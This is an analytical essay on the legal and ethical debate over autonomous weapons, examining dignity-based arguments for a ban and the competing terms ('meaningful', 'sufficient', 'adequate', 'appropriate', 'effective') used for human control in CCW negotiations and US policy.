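Like autonomous weapons, bombs do not recognise the people they kill. Sharkey accepts that autonomous weapons violate human dignity but denies that they are unique in this. One could argue that all killing in war violates dignity, or that every weapon causing extreme suffering does, including chemical and nuclear weapons. In a 2016 paper that Sharkey discusses, Saxton points out that war generally compromises dignity by sacrificing people to military objectives, and rejects the idea that a weapon's autonomy alone makes the difference.

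Defenders can reply that recognition has to come from whoever decides to kill, not from the weapon. A bomber crew may never see the people below, but somebody chose which building to bomb and when. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) makes a similar distinction, since it concerns attacks whose planners "do not stipulate specific times and places of force applications".

Mines are a harder case because nobody chooses a mine's victim. Heyns accepts the comparison and uses it to support his argument, writing in 2013 that the absence of a human decision was among the reasons for banning landmines. The ICRC, however, attributes the ban on anti-personnel mines to their indiscriminate effects. States could therefore support the ban without holding any view about dignity, so it is weak evidence that they accept the dignity argument.

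Human soldiers also kill with contempt, and Heyns's 2013 report concedes that robots would not act out of revenge, panic or prejudice, and that they "do not rape". The roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed giving military robots an "ethical governor" to make them comply with IHL, and some experts think that robots could comply better than people. Heyns replies that humans can also behave better than the law demands, which a machine built to meet the legal minimum will not do.

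This is a good reason to keep people in a position to show mercy, but it changes the original claim. A person killed by a contemptuous soldier had a chance of recognition but did not receive it. If respecting a victim's dignity requires actual recognition, that soldier violated it too, and human control is necessary but not enough. If it requires only a chance of recognition, the argument supports a weaker claim than the premise suggested.

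The victim might also prefer the more accurate weapon. Heyns expects this question to "haunt the debate", because a ban on fully autonomous weapons could lead to more deaths if machines became better than people at targeting. He answers that human rights law does not always require the safest course. It forbids torture even when torture might save lives, and limits mass surveillance even when it might expose terrorist plots. In his view, the right to life protects a dignified life, not merely biological survival.

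The comparison with torture is weaker than Heyns suggests. The law forbids anyone from torturing the prisoner, but a human soldier could lawfully kill the combatant whom the machine targets. Greater accuracy would also benefit nearby civilians, who might not accept a greater risk for the sake of a combatant's dignity, or even their own.

The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, whom Sharkey calls the main critic of the dignity argument, doubts that autonomous weapons in themselves demean anyone. Birnbacher confines dignity to individuals and to a short list of basic rights, such as the right not to suffer severe humiliation. On this view, civilians are the most likely to suffer a violation of dignity, because soldiers know what war involves and may be able to opt out, though conscripts often cannot. The intense dread of living under unpredictable weapons violates civilians' dignity, but missiles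 and remotely controlled drones can cause the same dread. If Birnbacher is right, a more accurate and predictable weapon should violate dignity less.

Heyns's reply that armies can often have both accuracy and human control is better than his reply about torture. He imagines a military commander in a building with several civilians, where IHL might permit an air strike that kills them all. A weapon that could enter the building and attack only the commander would spare the civilians. Heyns thinks this could count as meaningful human control because a human has identified the target, the space is confined and the weapon strikes soon after release. He suggests that armies may even be obliged to use accurate weapons that remain under such control. Dignity and saving lives then conflict mostly in cases where no human could decide in time or reach the weapon.

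Dignity is itself a disputed idea. Birnbacher complains that people apply it to the whole species, equate it with all of morality, or use it merely to express revulsion. Sharkey answers the first point by saying that each decision left to a machine could violate the dignity of the individual killed, so the argument need not rely on the dignity of the species.

Pop (2018), in *Autonomous weapon systems: A threat to human dignity?*, examined the claims of Asaro, Human Rights Watch and Heyns. Sharkey reports that Pop considered two accounts of dignity. The Kantian account treats dignity as an unconditional worth that comes from human autonomy, but then any force that interferes with human agency would violate dignity. The other account treats dignity as a noble rank that now belongs to everybody. Being killed by a lesser entity might insult a person of that rank, but opponents of the weapons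 do not argue this. Pop advised leaving dignity out of the debate until people can agree on what it means.

The legal basis is also uneven. Heyns acknowledges that many human rights treaties do not expressly include a right to dignity. The African Charter explicitly recognises such a right, but the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights mentions dignity only in passing and the European Convention on Human Rights does not recognise it as a right. Heyns also cites IHL provisions on dignity, including Article 3 common to the Geneva Conventions, but that article protects people taking no active part in hostilities, such as prisoners and the wounded.

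For soldiers who are still fighting, lawyers have to rely on the Martens clause, a long-standing provision that protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that treaties don't cover. Patrick Lin, whom Sharkey also discusses, concluded in 2015 that both dignity and the Martens clause needed clarification. So although the right to dignity is well established in some legal systems, it gives negotiators of a weapons treaty no settled rule to copy.

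Because of these difficulties, Sharkey concludes that dignity is not the most compelling reason for a ban. She puts more weight on machines' inability to tell civilians from combatants and to make moral judgements. Rosert and Sauer take the opposite position in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*. They warn that technology may enable machines to tell civilians from combatants, and that objecting to autonomous weapons on this ground implies that using them against combatants is acceptable.

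Rosert and Sauer have the stronger case on this point. Sharkey's preferred argument relies partly on a prediction about what machines will never be able to do, so it weakens whenever they improve. The dignity argument does not depend on such a prediction, though it will not persuade a government that rejects its premise about recognition.

### An interceptor and an accurate weapon against people

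The dignity argument holds that people have a claim to recognition and mercy and should not be treated as data by software. It hardly applies to Israel's Iron Dome, which fires at incoming rockets. Amoroso and Tamburrini, who count dignity among three grounds for human control, accept that supervision and a power of veto may be enough for such purely defensive systems. For weapons that attack people, they want a human to approve each target even where no civilians are present, so that someone can check for people who are wounded or surrendering. An interceptor could still hit an airliner or drop debris on a street, but IHL's rules on precautions already address those risks.

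Suppose a drone that hunts people never mistakes a civilian for a combatant and always notices a surrender, and a commander releases it only where it will harm no civilians. The commander could judge before launch that every strike would be lawful. Most of the usual objections would then fail, but the dignity argument would apply in full because no human would decide whether any particular person should be killed.

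Autonomous drones have already killed soldiers, though not necessarily with great accuracy. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine about two years earlier, in which ten drones struck a field and killed at least two combatants. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI identified the targets, and that the people launching the drones knew only that "everything will be dead" wherever they sent them. If only soldiers were there, choosing that field may have satisfied the rule of distinction. Heyns treats choosing an area without civilians as human control from what he calls the "wider loop", but that choice does not involve recognising anyone in the area.

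A crewed tank falls between the interceptor and the drone, because the target profile describes a vehicle but the strike will probably kill people. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) concluded that the combined concerns about human agency, moral responsibility and dignity might rule out anti-personnel autonomous weapons, and might even limit those aimed at objects, depending on the danger to people. A defender of anti-tank systems could answer the complaint about data by saying that the weapon treats only the tank as data. The crew would still have no more chance of mercy than infantry in a field.

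### A duty of control or a ban

Heyns derives a duty of control from the argument. He wants to ban autonomous weapons that are not under meaningful human control, but sees no special reason to ban those that are. According to *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, most of the literature on dignity similarly holds that using these weapons without such control violates dignity and should therefore be illegal. Owuamanam (2026) goes further in *The machines must not choose who dies*. He wants meaningful human control over any attack on a human being by an autonomous system, and a treaty prohibiting autonomous weapons designed to target people.

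Whether a duty of control differs from a ban on autonomous weapons depends on what counts as recognising the victims. If the person who decides must recognise each victim individually, the duty amounts to a ban, because the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target. If it is enough for a commander to recognise a group in advance, such as the soldiers holding a trench, the duty would permit some weapons that a ban would forbid.

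A ban on target profiles that represent people would be easier to apply, because officials reviewing a weapon can examine its target profile but not what a future commander will have in mind. However, the ban would leave out many cases, such as munitions that target trucks on civilian roads. The NGO Article 36 argued for the ban in 2019 but stressed that it would not be enough by itself.

In August 2026 the draft elements before the GGE contained no ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed adding one. It would prohibit states from developing or using systems "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or with a target profile that otherwise represents people. The wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. The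 ICRC also wanted to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships.

The ICRC did not rely on dignity in its specific reasons for the ban. It repeated its concern about breaches of IHL. It also warned that police might use the weapons in ways that human rights law would probably not allow, and that armed groups, criminals and terrorists might acquire them.

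In its public appeals, the ICRC has argued more openly from ethics. Its former president Peter Maurer said that its recommendation rested on "ethical considerations to safeguard humanity" as well as on IHL. *Advocating for A Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons Systems* records that in October 2023 Maurer's successor, Mirjana Spoljaric, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres called the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral line that we must not cross". The two renewed their appeal in August 2026. In an advocacy paper from the same month, the ICRC (2026) identified "effectively delegating life-and-death decisions to machines" as the ethical problem. On 3 December, it discussed the proposed ban again on its blog, in *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026).

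The working paper's emphasis may reflect its audience. A government that distrusts talk of dignity might still worry about criminals with autonomous weapons, and the consensus rule makes its support necessary. But Stop Killer Robots, the campaign that Article 36 helped to found, warned in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) that the growing focus on legal compliance risked downplaying "the broader importance of meaningful human control". The campaign also insisted that states must prohibit anti-personnel systems.

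The hypothetical drone shows why the campaign is right to worry. If states judge control only by whether attacks are lawful, they will have little reason to object to the drone once they trust its test results. The ICRC's earlier position gave them more grounds to object. *Autonomous weapon systems & the dictates of public conscience* (2017), on the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, reports that the ICRC had asked states to determine what human control they needed "at a minimum" for compliance with IHL and "in addition" to satisfy ethical considerations. A state that accepted both purposes could agree that every strike by the drone would be lawful and still refuse to let it choose whom to kill.

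## "Sufficient", "adequate" and "necessary" control

Delegations in Geneva have used "sufficient", "adequate" and "necessary" as alternatives to "meaningful". All three terms depend on a purpose, "sufficient" most obviously. Control can be enough for one purpose and too little for another, as the ICRC's separate treatment of law and ethics implies, so anyone who calls control "sufficient" has to say what it is sufficient for.

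### France, Germany and "sufficient" control

In a working paper for the first GGE meeting in November 2017, France and Germany wrote that "humans should … continue to exert sufficient control", as Article 36 quotes them. The two governments wanted a political declaration and a code of conduct instead of a treaty. In a letter to France, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) complained that such proposals lacked "moral and logical coherence".

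France and Germany argued that the term "lethal autonomous weapon systems" should refer to "fully autonomous lethal weapons systems", but then suggested that these could remain under sufficient human control. Article 36 called this "a confusing approach to definition". If "fully autonomous" means without meaningful human control, as it did for campaigners and the Dutch government, then a fully autonomous weapon under sufficient control is a contradiction.

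France and Germany may have meant only that the weapon performs all the critical functions by itself once someone has activated it. The ship's gun does this in automatic mode, and its crew can still watch and stop it. On this reading, "fully autonomous" no longer identifies the unacceptable weapons, and whether a weapon is acceptable depends on what counts as "sufficient" control. A government could then approve almost any degree of autonomy by declaring the remaining control sufficient.

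France later removed the contradiction. In *Possible consensus recommendations in relation to the clarification, consideration and development* (2021), a paper for the GGE, France proposed that states give up "fully" autonomous lethal weapons and regulate "partially" autonomous ones. The paper defined a fully autonomous system as one that can act without any human supervision or dependence on a chain of command, by setting its own objectives or changing its programme or mission without human validation. A partially autonomous system can identify and engage targets itself, but within a framework that military commanders set. France asked for "sufficient human control" only over the partially autonomous systems.

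This means states would give up very little, since few armies want a weapon that sets its own objectives. The munition that hunts for trucks counts as partially autonomous however large a district it searches, because a commander assigned the mission. Whether it is acceptable therefore depends on what France means by sufficient control. The paper says that humans must always define and validate the rules of use, the rules of engagement and "a precise framework for the mission", and must "make critical decisions over the use of force".

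That is much more informative than the phrase from 2017. But "critical decisions" can hardly include every decision to strike, because the same paper allows these weapons "decision-making autonomy" in engagement. A mission framework can also be precise but very broad, such as one that covers any army truck in the province until the end of the month.

Germany faced criticism at home for leaving "human control" undefined. In *Preventive Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a paper for the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, Dahlmann and Dickow (2019) argued that the government should define the term before seeking to outlaw autonomous weapons internationally. They suggested that the defence ministry define it in a strategic document.

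### Sufficient for what?

France's 2021 paper sets out three principles for partially autonomous weapons. States should ensure full compliance with IHL, preserve the responsibility of operators and commanders, and maintain "a sufficient degree of human-machine interaction". France lists the interaction as a separate principle and does not specify what it should be sufficient for.

A hypothetical case, which no state has proposed, shows why the purpose of control matters. Suppose a commander wants to stop supplies from reaching the front along a valley road, and has a loitering munition that recognises army trucks. Each truck has a driver, and civilians also use the road. The commander might want enough control to obey IHL, to ensure that someone can be held accountable, or to respect the drivers' dignity.

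If the only purpose of human control is to obey IHL, the commander needs to be confident that every strike will be lawful. Suppose the munition mistakes one civilian truck in twenty for an army truck. The commander may then have to release it only when civilians are off the road, or have an operator check each target. Engineers later improve it until it mistakes only one civilian truck in a hundred thousand and reliably holds fire when civilians are close to a target. The operator's checks now prevent almost no unlawful strikes, and a tired operator might introduce errors. The commander could lawfully drop the checks, and perhaps exercise no control after activation.

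Some control before activation would still be required, because IHL places its duties on people and somebody must still decide to attack. The commander would also have to limit how long the munition flies or keep a way of recalling it. A truck worth destroying on Monday may offer no military advantage on Wednesday if the two sides have agreed a ceasefire, and a munition that recognises trucks perfectly could still attack it. So a more reliable machine reduces the control that IHL requires, but the relevant reliability includes more than accuracy in recognising trucks.

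Accountability is less consistently related to reliability. To be held accountable for a strike, a commander must have known enough about the munition and the road to foresee what might happen. Better engineering can make accountability harder to assign, because it is difficult to blame someone for failing to foresee an error that happens once in a hundred thousand times.

The amount of control needed also depends on the kind of accountability sought. For violations that nobody intended, Crootof proposes a separate regime of "war torts" to establish the fault of states and compensate victims. A state could pay compensation for a strike over which no officer had any control. But a court that tries an officer needs to know what the officer understood and chose, so the officer would need training and an intelligible display, and the court would probably need a record of what the display showed.

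If the purpose is to respect the drivers' dignity, on the view that a person must decide who is to be killed, the munition's error rate makes no difference. The improved munition kills the right drivers more often, but nobody has considered those drivers any more than before. How much control dignity requires depends on whether the commander must consider each driver or may consider them as a group, and the engineers' improvements change neither requirement.

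If control were a single quantity, the amount sufficient for all three purposes would be whatever the most demanding one required. For the early munition, the most demanding purpose might be obeying IHL. For the improved one, it would probably be dignity, at least if the commander must consider each driver. But the purposes also require different kinds of control, since a record that helps a court does not help the driver. A state that accepted all three purposes would have to combine their requirements, and the result could be stricter than any one of them.

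Governments disagree about which purposes human control should serve. The main provision on control in the December 2025 draft of the CCW GGE on LAWS bases the need for human judgement and control on compliance with international law, "in particular IHL". Ethics appears only in one of the measures that follow, as "due regard for ethical considerations". The draft covers accountability in a separate part.

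At the GGE's second session of 2026, Panama's delegate pointed out that IHL is not the only branch of international law that applies in armed conflict, and mentioned human rights law, according to a United Nations transcript. The dignity argument draws on human rights law, so control that is sufficient for compliance with all of international law might have to satisfy that argument too.

Türkiye took a much narrower view as the GGE finished its work in September 2026. According to another United Nations transcript, it stated its understanding that references to control and judgement create no legal standards beyond existing IHL and do not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. If Türkiye is right, control is sufficient whenever the attack is lawful. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, French officials had already suggested in 2017 that autonomous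 weapons might be more accurate than systems under human control. For a government that cares only about legal compliance, greater accuracy would be a reason to require less control.

In a report for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of scholars that campaigns for limits on military robots, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) treat meaningful human control as a placeholder. They fill it in by working out what control would answer the ethical and legal objections to autonomous weapons. This makes clear which purpose each requirement serves, though governments may still disagree about the objections.

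### Two meanings of "necessary"

South Africa supported "necessary human control" at the CCW's expert meeting in April 2016. Article 36 quotes its delegate as calling this "a requirement that my delegation is supportive of".

"Necessary" can mean whatever a rule requires, as when a traveller has the necessary papers to enter a country. In this sense, "necessary control" is very close to "sufficient control" and leaves the same question open, because someone still has to identify the rule. South Africa gave some idea of the rules it has in mind in a later statement, where it placed autonomous weapons within the framework of both human rights law and IHL and described itself as committed to human dignity.

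"Necessary" can also describe a condition without which something fails. Poland used the idea this way in 2016 when it called significant human control a "prerequisite", according to *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2016). Logicians distinguish a necessary condition from a sufficient one, which guarantees the result. Fuel is necessary for driving a car but not sufficient, since the car also needs an engine and a driver.

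An off-switch shows why the distinction matters for weapons. Suppose an operator can switch off the truck-hunting munition at any moment but receives no pictures or reports from it. The switch may well be necessary, because without it nobody could stop the munition when a ceasefire begins. But it is not sufficient, because the operator would not know if the munition was diving towards a school bus. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise that the weapon had a necessary element of human control, and a careless reader might think it had all the control it needed.

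The draft of the CCW GGE on LAWS avoids this confusion by making deactivation one of several measures, and it does not treat an off-switch as necessary. Under the draft, states should ensure that the weapons can be deactivated in time "and/or" have a mechanism that destroys, deactivates or neutralises them automatically, so a munition that nobody could recall would satisfy this measure if it had a suitable timer.

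In 2014 ICRAC proposed three conditions for meaningful human control and described them as the "minimum necessary". As Crootof quotes them, a commander or operator must have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area", must participate mentally in the attack with enough time to deliberate, and must have a means of quickly suspending or aborting it.

One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a condition is necessary. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gave several. They wrote that soldiers have lacked perfect, real-time knowledge of the target area since at least the catapult, and that nobody can call back a rock after throwing it.

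This objection works against conditions that apply to every weapon, but is weaker against those that depend on how a weapon is used. A thrown rock lands within seconds, so the situation has little time to change, whereas a munition may circle for hours while people come and go below it. Article 36 makes its condition depend on time in this way, saying in its 2016 paper only that a capacity for timely intervention "may be necessary" for a system that operates over a longer period.

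Lists of necessary conditions are better suited to banning weapons than to approving them. If an off-switch is necessary for a certain kind of munition, officials can reject a design that has none without examining anything else. But they can approve a design for meeting every condition on the list only if they know the list is complete. South Africa's phrase could mean either a complete standard or a set of minimum conditions, and a treaty that used it would have to specify which.

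### The Holy See and "adequate" control

The Holy See, which is a party to the CCW and wants a ban on these weapons, has repeatedly used "adequate". Vatican News' *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots* (2021) reported that the Holy See's representative, John Putzer, called for "adequate, meaningful, and consistent human supervision over weapon systems". Putzer argued that only humans can see the results of their actions and understand the connection between cause and effect. The Holy See's *Statement at the opening of Working Group II on Emerging Technologies* repeats the phrase with "oversight" instead of "supervision", and also warns of weapons that lack "the appropriate human control". In another statement, the Holy See expressed concern about new weapons developed "without adequate human oversight".

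The Holy See may have included both "adequate" and "meaningful" in the formula because it thinks each word adds something, or it may have used several adjectives for emphasis. Combining them can appeal to delegations that prefer different words, but it makes it harder to tell what a weapon would need to satisfy each one.

In ordinary English, "sufficient" mostly concerns quantity, while "adequate" often includes a judgement of quality. If an army assigns five operators to watch five munitions, one for each, that may be a sufficient number of people. But their supervision is not adequate if they have had an hour's training and their video is too blurred for them to tell a truck from a bus. A lawyer might use "adequate" to argue that officials must examine the quality of control as well as the amount.

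In practice the difference between "sufficient" and "adequate" is slight, because "sufficient" can cover quality too. For example, the five operators do not have sufficient training or sufficiently clear pictures. Both words mean good enough for a purpose, and both can sound grudging, as when a school report calls a pupil's work adequate.

People in the debate have often treated these terms as equivalent. CNAS (2015) referred to control that people might consider "meaningful, effective, adequate, etc." At the GGE's second session of 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, one delegate wanted a weapon to be "sufficiently or adequately predictable and explainable" to inform human judgement and ensure compliance with IHL. The delegate would accept either adverb but wanted one of them, because some delegations insisted on terms such as "predictable" that have technical meanings.

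The most important practical use of "adequate" in the drafts is probably to qualify predictability. A rule that a weapon must be predictable could, if read strictly, prohibit nearly every weapon, since nobody can completely predict the effects of force. Requiring a weapon to be "adequately predictable" sets a lower and more flexible standard.

An earlier version of the rolling text required states to ensure that the weapons' effects were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for using them. The December 2025 draft says instead that those responsible must be able to have the effects "adequately anticipated and controlled". In January 2026, Human Rights Watch objected to the loss of the four characteristics and wanted them back, but it did not object to the word "adequately". The loss of "traceable" and "explainable" matters more than any difference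 between "adequately" and "sufficiently", because an investigator may need the effects to be both traceable and explainable to find out why a weapon struck a particular truck.

### Is a minimum a weakness?

A campaigner might dislike "sufficient" because, as Article 36 noted, it implies a minimum. If a treaty sets a minimum, armed forces and manufacturers have an incentive to meet it as cheaply as they can, and a government that does so can claim to have done everything the treaty requires.

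The easiest way to meet a minimum may be to provide control in form only. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP, 2024) warned the GGE that automation bias could leave states with weapons whose human oversight was "meaningful", "effective" or "appropriate" only in name. Such oversight would make the weapons look lawful without preventing mistakes. The Centre's examples show that a government can provide nominal control under any adjective, including the more ambitious "meaningful".

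Officials can test a weapon against a minimum standard. They can refuse to approve a weapon that falls below it, and if they approve the weapon anyway, other governments can cite the standard to criticise the decision. It is much harder to show that a government has failed to pursue an ideal. A minimum also leaves states free to adopt stricter rules for their own forces, so a state that wants to respect dignity can do more than a treaty based only on IHL requires.

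But calling control "sufficient" does not create a test. Article 36 recognised this in 2016, when it wrote that each element of control has its own "tests of 'sufficiency'", which a weapon has to pass for the overall control to be sufficient. Its example was a system that attacks the individual vehicles in a group of fighting vehicles. Using it might be reasonable if the group is in a bounded area that the commander knows about. As the vehicles spread over a larger area, the commander understands less about each place where the weapon might strike. At some point the commander knows too little to make a legal judgement, but existing law does not define that point.

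The tests for weapon reviews in the 2017 paper also use the word "sufficient". For example, officials ask whether a system provides "sufficient capacity for intervention" after activation. Article 36 therefore explains "meaningful" control largely in terms of sufficiency, even though it had preferred "meaningful" to "sufficient" a year earlier. This is consistent if "meaningful" expresses the principle and the tests of sufficiency apply it, but it suggests that a treaty requiring "sufficient" control could use the same tests and produce the same results.

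Crootof points out a limit to this kind of explanation. CNAS had listed informed decisions, sufficient information and proper training among the essential components of meaningful human control. Crootof expected states to stop arguing about "meaningful" and start arguing about what counted as informed, sufficient or proper. She still considered the shift productive, and with good reason, since delegates can discuss how large an area a commander can understand much more easily than whether control is meaningful. The argument ends only when states agree on limits, such as a maximum area or number of strikes, or give somebody the authority to set them.

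Even a clear minimum level of control needs a consequence for weapons that fall below it. Without the explicit ban that Human Rights Watch wanted, officials who found that a weapon allowed too little control could recommend changes, but the 2025 draft's provision on control would give them no explicit ground for rejecting the weapon. To reject it, they would have to rely on the draft's separate prohibitions, such as the one on weapons that nobody can use in compliance with IHL.

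### Crootof's floor

The "meaningful floor" in the title of Crootof's article is the existing rules on attack, not a minimum amount of human control. She thinks interpretations of "meaningful human control" must not weaken the protection those rules provide.

In some cases the minimum level of control is therefore also the maximum. Some defensive weapons can detect and engage an incoming threat before any human knows it exists. Crootof argues that if states required a person to participate actively in each of these engagements, they might expose troops to unnecessary danger. She makes a similar point about cyber defence, where attacks happen too fast for a person to approve every response. Requiring approval would leave the defenders less protected, even though it would give them more control.

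The proposal is a useful counter to the assumption that more control is always better. A state could combine it with a minimum, requiring commanders to exercise a certain amount of control except where this would cause more harm. However, Crootof allows no trade-off and would reject "outright" any definition that increases the risk for the sake of control. IHL is less absolute, because it requires attackers to take feasible precautions to protect civilians even when these involve some danger to their own troops.

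Crootof's rule also favours the view that control serves only to reduce harm. On that view, it makes sense to give up control whenever it increases harm. But someone who believes that a person must decide who is killed might accept some extra risk to ensure this. Suppose an officer needs ten seconds to look at each truck before the munition strikes, and the delay gives the enemy a slightly better chance of firing back. Crootof's rule appears to prohibit requiring this delay, even if the officer's own government thinks it is worth the risk.

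## "Appropriate" and "effective" control, and "judgement" in place of "control"

American policy already uses the word "appropriate", which allows for the possibility that more human control can make an attack worse. A minimum rules out only too little control, but an army can also miss the appropriate amount by giving people too much to do. The appropriate amount also depends on the situation. A crew might leave its ship's gun in automatic mode far out at sea but fire it manually near a busy airport. Somebody has to notice the difference and decide what it requires, and the word "appropriate" doesn't specify who.

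### The American formula

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, governs how the US military develops and uses weapon systems with autonomous functions. It requires that they be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This phrase has been in the directive since the first version in 2012.

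The United States gave its reasons in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the GGE. It argued that no single level of human judgement suits every context. The right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and operations, and even between the functions of one weapon, because computers do some tasks better than people. Less human involvement might be more appropriate, for example, with the Phalanx gun, the Aegis system and the Patriot system, which can all hit incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner. The United States expected such cases to become more common as engineers improve autonomous functions.

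The United States cared most that weapons carry out the intentions of the people using them. The directive is meant to prevent "unintended engagements", which include accidental attacks on civilians or friendly forces. A strike on an authorised target can also be unintended, for example if negotiators have agreed a ceasefire since the authorisation. The weapon must therefore finish its task within a time that fits the commander's intentions, or else break off or ask the operator for more input. The 2023 version adds a geographic area to this requirement.

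The United States described its formula as a deliberate decision to permit weapons programmed to make "decisions" related to targeting. *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) lists, among the uses of autonomy, engaging specific targets that the operator did not know of when activating the weapon. Under the American formula, then, a commander can exercise judgement about an area and a type of target without judging each target. A munition that searches for trucks could probably meet the requirement if it were limited in time and area.

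Within the US military, the directive does settle who decides. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the armed forces field them. The directive exempts some defensive weapons that an operator supervises, such as those protecting a crewed ship from fast or massed attacks, provided that they target only equipment. The ship's gun would probably qualify for this exemption, while a new truck-hunting munition would need approval. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that certain officials can waive the reviews "in cases of urgent military need". It also cited a department spokesperson's reported 2019 statement that no weapon had yet required a review.

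On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update the 2023 version of its directive within 90 days and to review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). A week later Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the department would reduce the risks of a revision that shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). The 90 days ended in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version.

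Congress has also taken up the American term "judgement". Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that a defence bill a Senate committee approved on 10 June would impose rules emphasising human judgement, though it also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The bill does not detail what that judgement would look like, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

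### Who decides what is appropriate

The obvious objection to "appropriate" in a treaty is that each state would judge itself. The United States did not want an international standard. It argued in 2018 that new technology might soon make one obsolete, and that states should exchange good practice and run their own reviews, guided by the principles of the law of war. A government that thought an hour of planning was enough for a six-hour hunt over a populated district could call this level of judgement appropriate. Other governments might disagree, but nothing in the word would show that it was wrong.

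Defenders of the word can reply that no fixed standard suits both the ship's gun and the munition that hunts trucks. If a person had to approve every target, the ship might be hit before anyone had read the screen. If the standard only required an operator to watch and be able to intervene, one tired operator could supervise the munition over a market town.

This is a good argument for letting the required control vary, but it doesn't follow that each state should decide how it varies. States could agree in advance what kind of control each situation requires. For instance, they might require a person to approve each target wherever civilians live, but accept supervision alone for guns that fire at missiles over the open sea. The Pentagon's own directive sorts weapons by target, purpose and supervision, although only to determine which ones need senior approval. The argument about obsolescence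 is also weaker against these rules, because a rule that depends on the presence of civilians wouldn't soon be out of date, as a maximum error rate for a sensor might be.

### "Context-appropriate" control and the chair's question

The GGE's rolling text calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Adding "context" at least specifies that the control must suit the situation in which the weapon operates. Brazil explained in May 2025 that the context includes the nature of the system, its environment and its mission.

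The chair of the GGE, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had circulated a background paper on the phrase that month and invited states to discuss it online. Varella (2025), in *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS*, recorded the discussion. The chair asked whether IHL always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages targets, or whether "context-appropriate" means that people can sometimes exercise control indirectly, for instance before the system selects a target. He also asked which contextual features should determine the amount and timing of control. Human Rights Watch (2025) noted that he had put these questions to the GGE in March.

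Australia, Brazil, France and Germany answered that direct control is not always necessary. Germany expected people to exercise control mostly before the weapon selects its targets. France wanted people to exercise it during development and programming, and when setting the mission's limits in time, space and objectives. It added that some situations would require more direct control during use, such as the ability to deactivate the weapon where feasible. Russia also accepted indirect means, including limits on targets and duration, but insisted that each state should choose its own means of control.

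The ICRC agreed that people need not have direct physical control of the weapon at all times if they keep control over its effects. Austria held that control is needed during both development and engagement. It described indirect control as control of a different quality, and did not accept that it is simply earlier control.

Human Rights Watch found "direct" and "indirect" control hard to discuss without definitions. It read the background paper as implying that off-switches are a direct form of control and pre-set limits an indirect one. It pointed out that the value of an off-switch depends on how much time the operator has to use it, and the value of pre-set limits depends on how far in advance they were set. It argued that control is meaningful only if people exercise it at the time of the attack, because the proportionality test requires a judgement about a situation that may be changing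 quickly.

Whether this contradicts the majority depends partly on when an attack begins. In the ICRC's view, it begins when the user activates the system, so a commander who sets tight limits just before launch exercises control at the time of the attack. If the attack begins only when a truck comes into view, the same commander exercised control too early. States could therefore agree that control must coincide with the attack and still disagree about whether anyone must be watching when the munition dives.

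Human Rights Watch also objected to letting the context set the level of control, which it thought should "determine whether a context is appropriate not the other way around". On this approach, officials would first establish how much an operator can see and do, then rule out the places where that is too little. A commander could not justify weaker supervision by calling a district remote. Human Rights Watch also doubted that the weapons would stay in remote places, since weapons tend to spread once they exist.

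Israel, Russia and the United States opposed the phrase "meaningful human control". The United States said that it was new, that IHL did not require it, and that it would lead to "a subjective approach that varies in its implementation" from state to state. The same complaint applies to "appropriate levels of human judgment". But the American position has some logic, because senior Pentagon officials can settle what "appropriate" means for a particular weapon, and nobody can do that for the CCW's parties.

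Even supporters wanted more detail. Britain and Australia accepted that human control is not a separate requirement of IHL, and defended it as a way of complying with the law. If the phrase stayed in the text, South Korea wanted a footnote or a single page explaining it, and Austria suggested an annex with examples of good practice. Article 36 called such phrases an "overarching shorthand" that needs more specific obligations to give it substance. The CCW GGE on LAWS did this in its December 2025 draft, which follows the phrase with a list of measures, beginning with a responsible chain of command and a human assessment of legal obligations.

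The phrase itself allows a state to exercise all its control before launch. In early 2026, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, a few participants asked the GGE to specify that people must always retain judgement and control over the critical functions. That requirement could rule out a munition that selects its targets unattended, depending on what "over" means.

### "Effective" control

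Human Rights Watch (2018) told the GGE that states added adjectives such as "meaningful", "effective" and "appropriate" to stress that control should not be illusory. The word "effective" stresses this by making results the test of control. An off-switch is not effective if its signal reaches the munition after the strike, however carefully the operator was watching. Engineers can test this, for example by ordering a munition to abandon a hundred dives, starting from different distances, and counting how often it does so in time.

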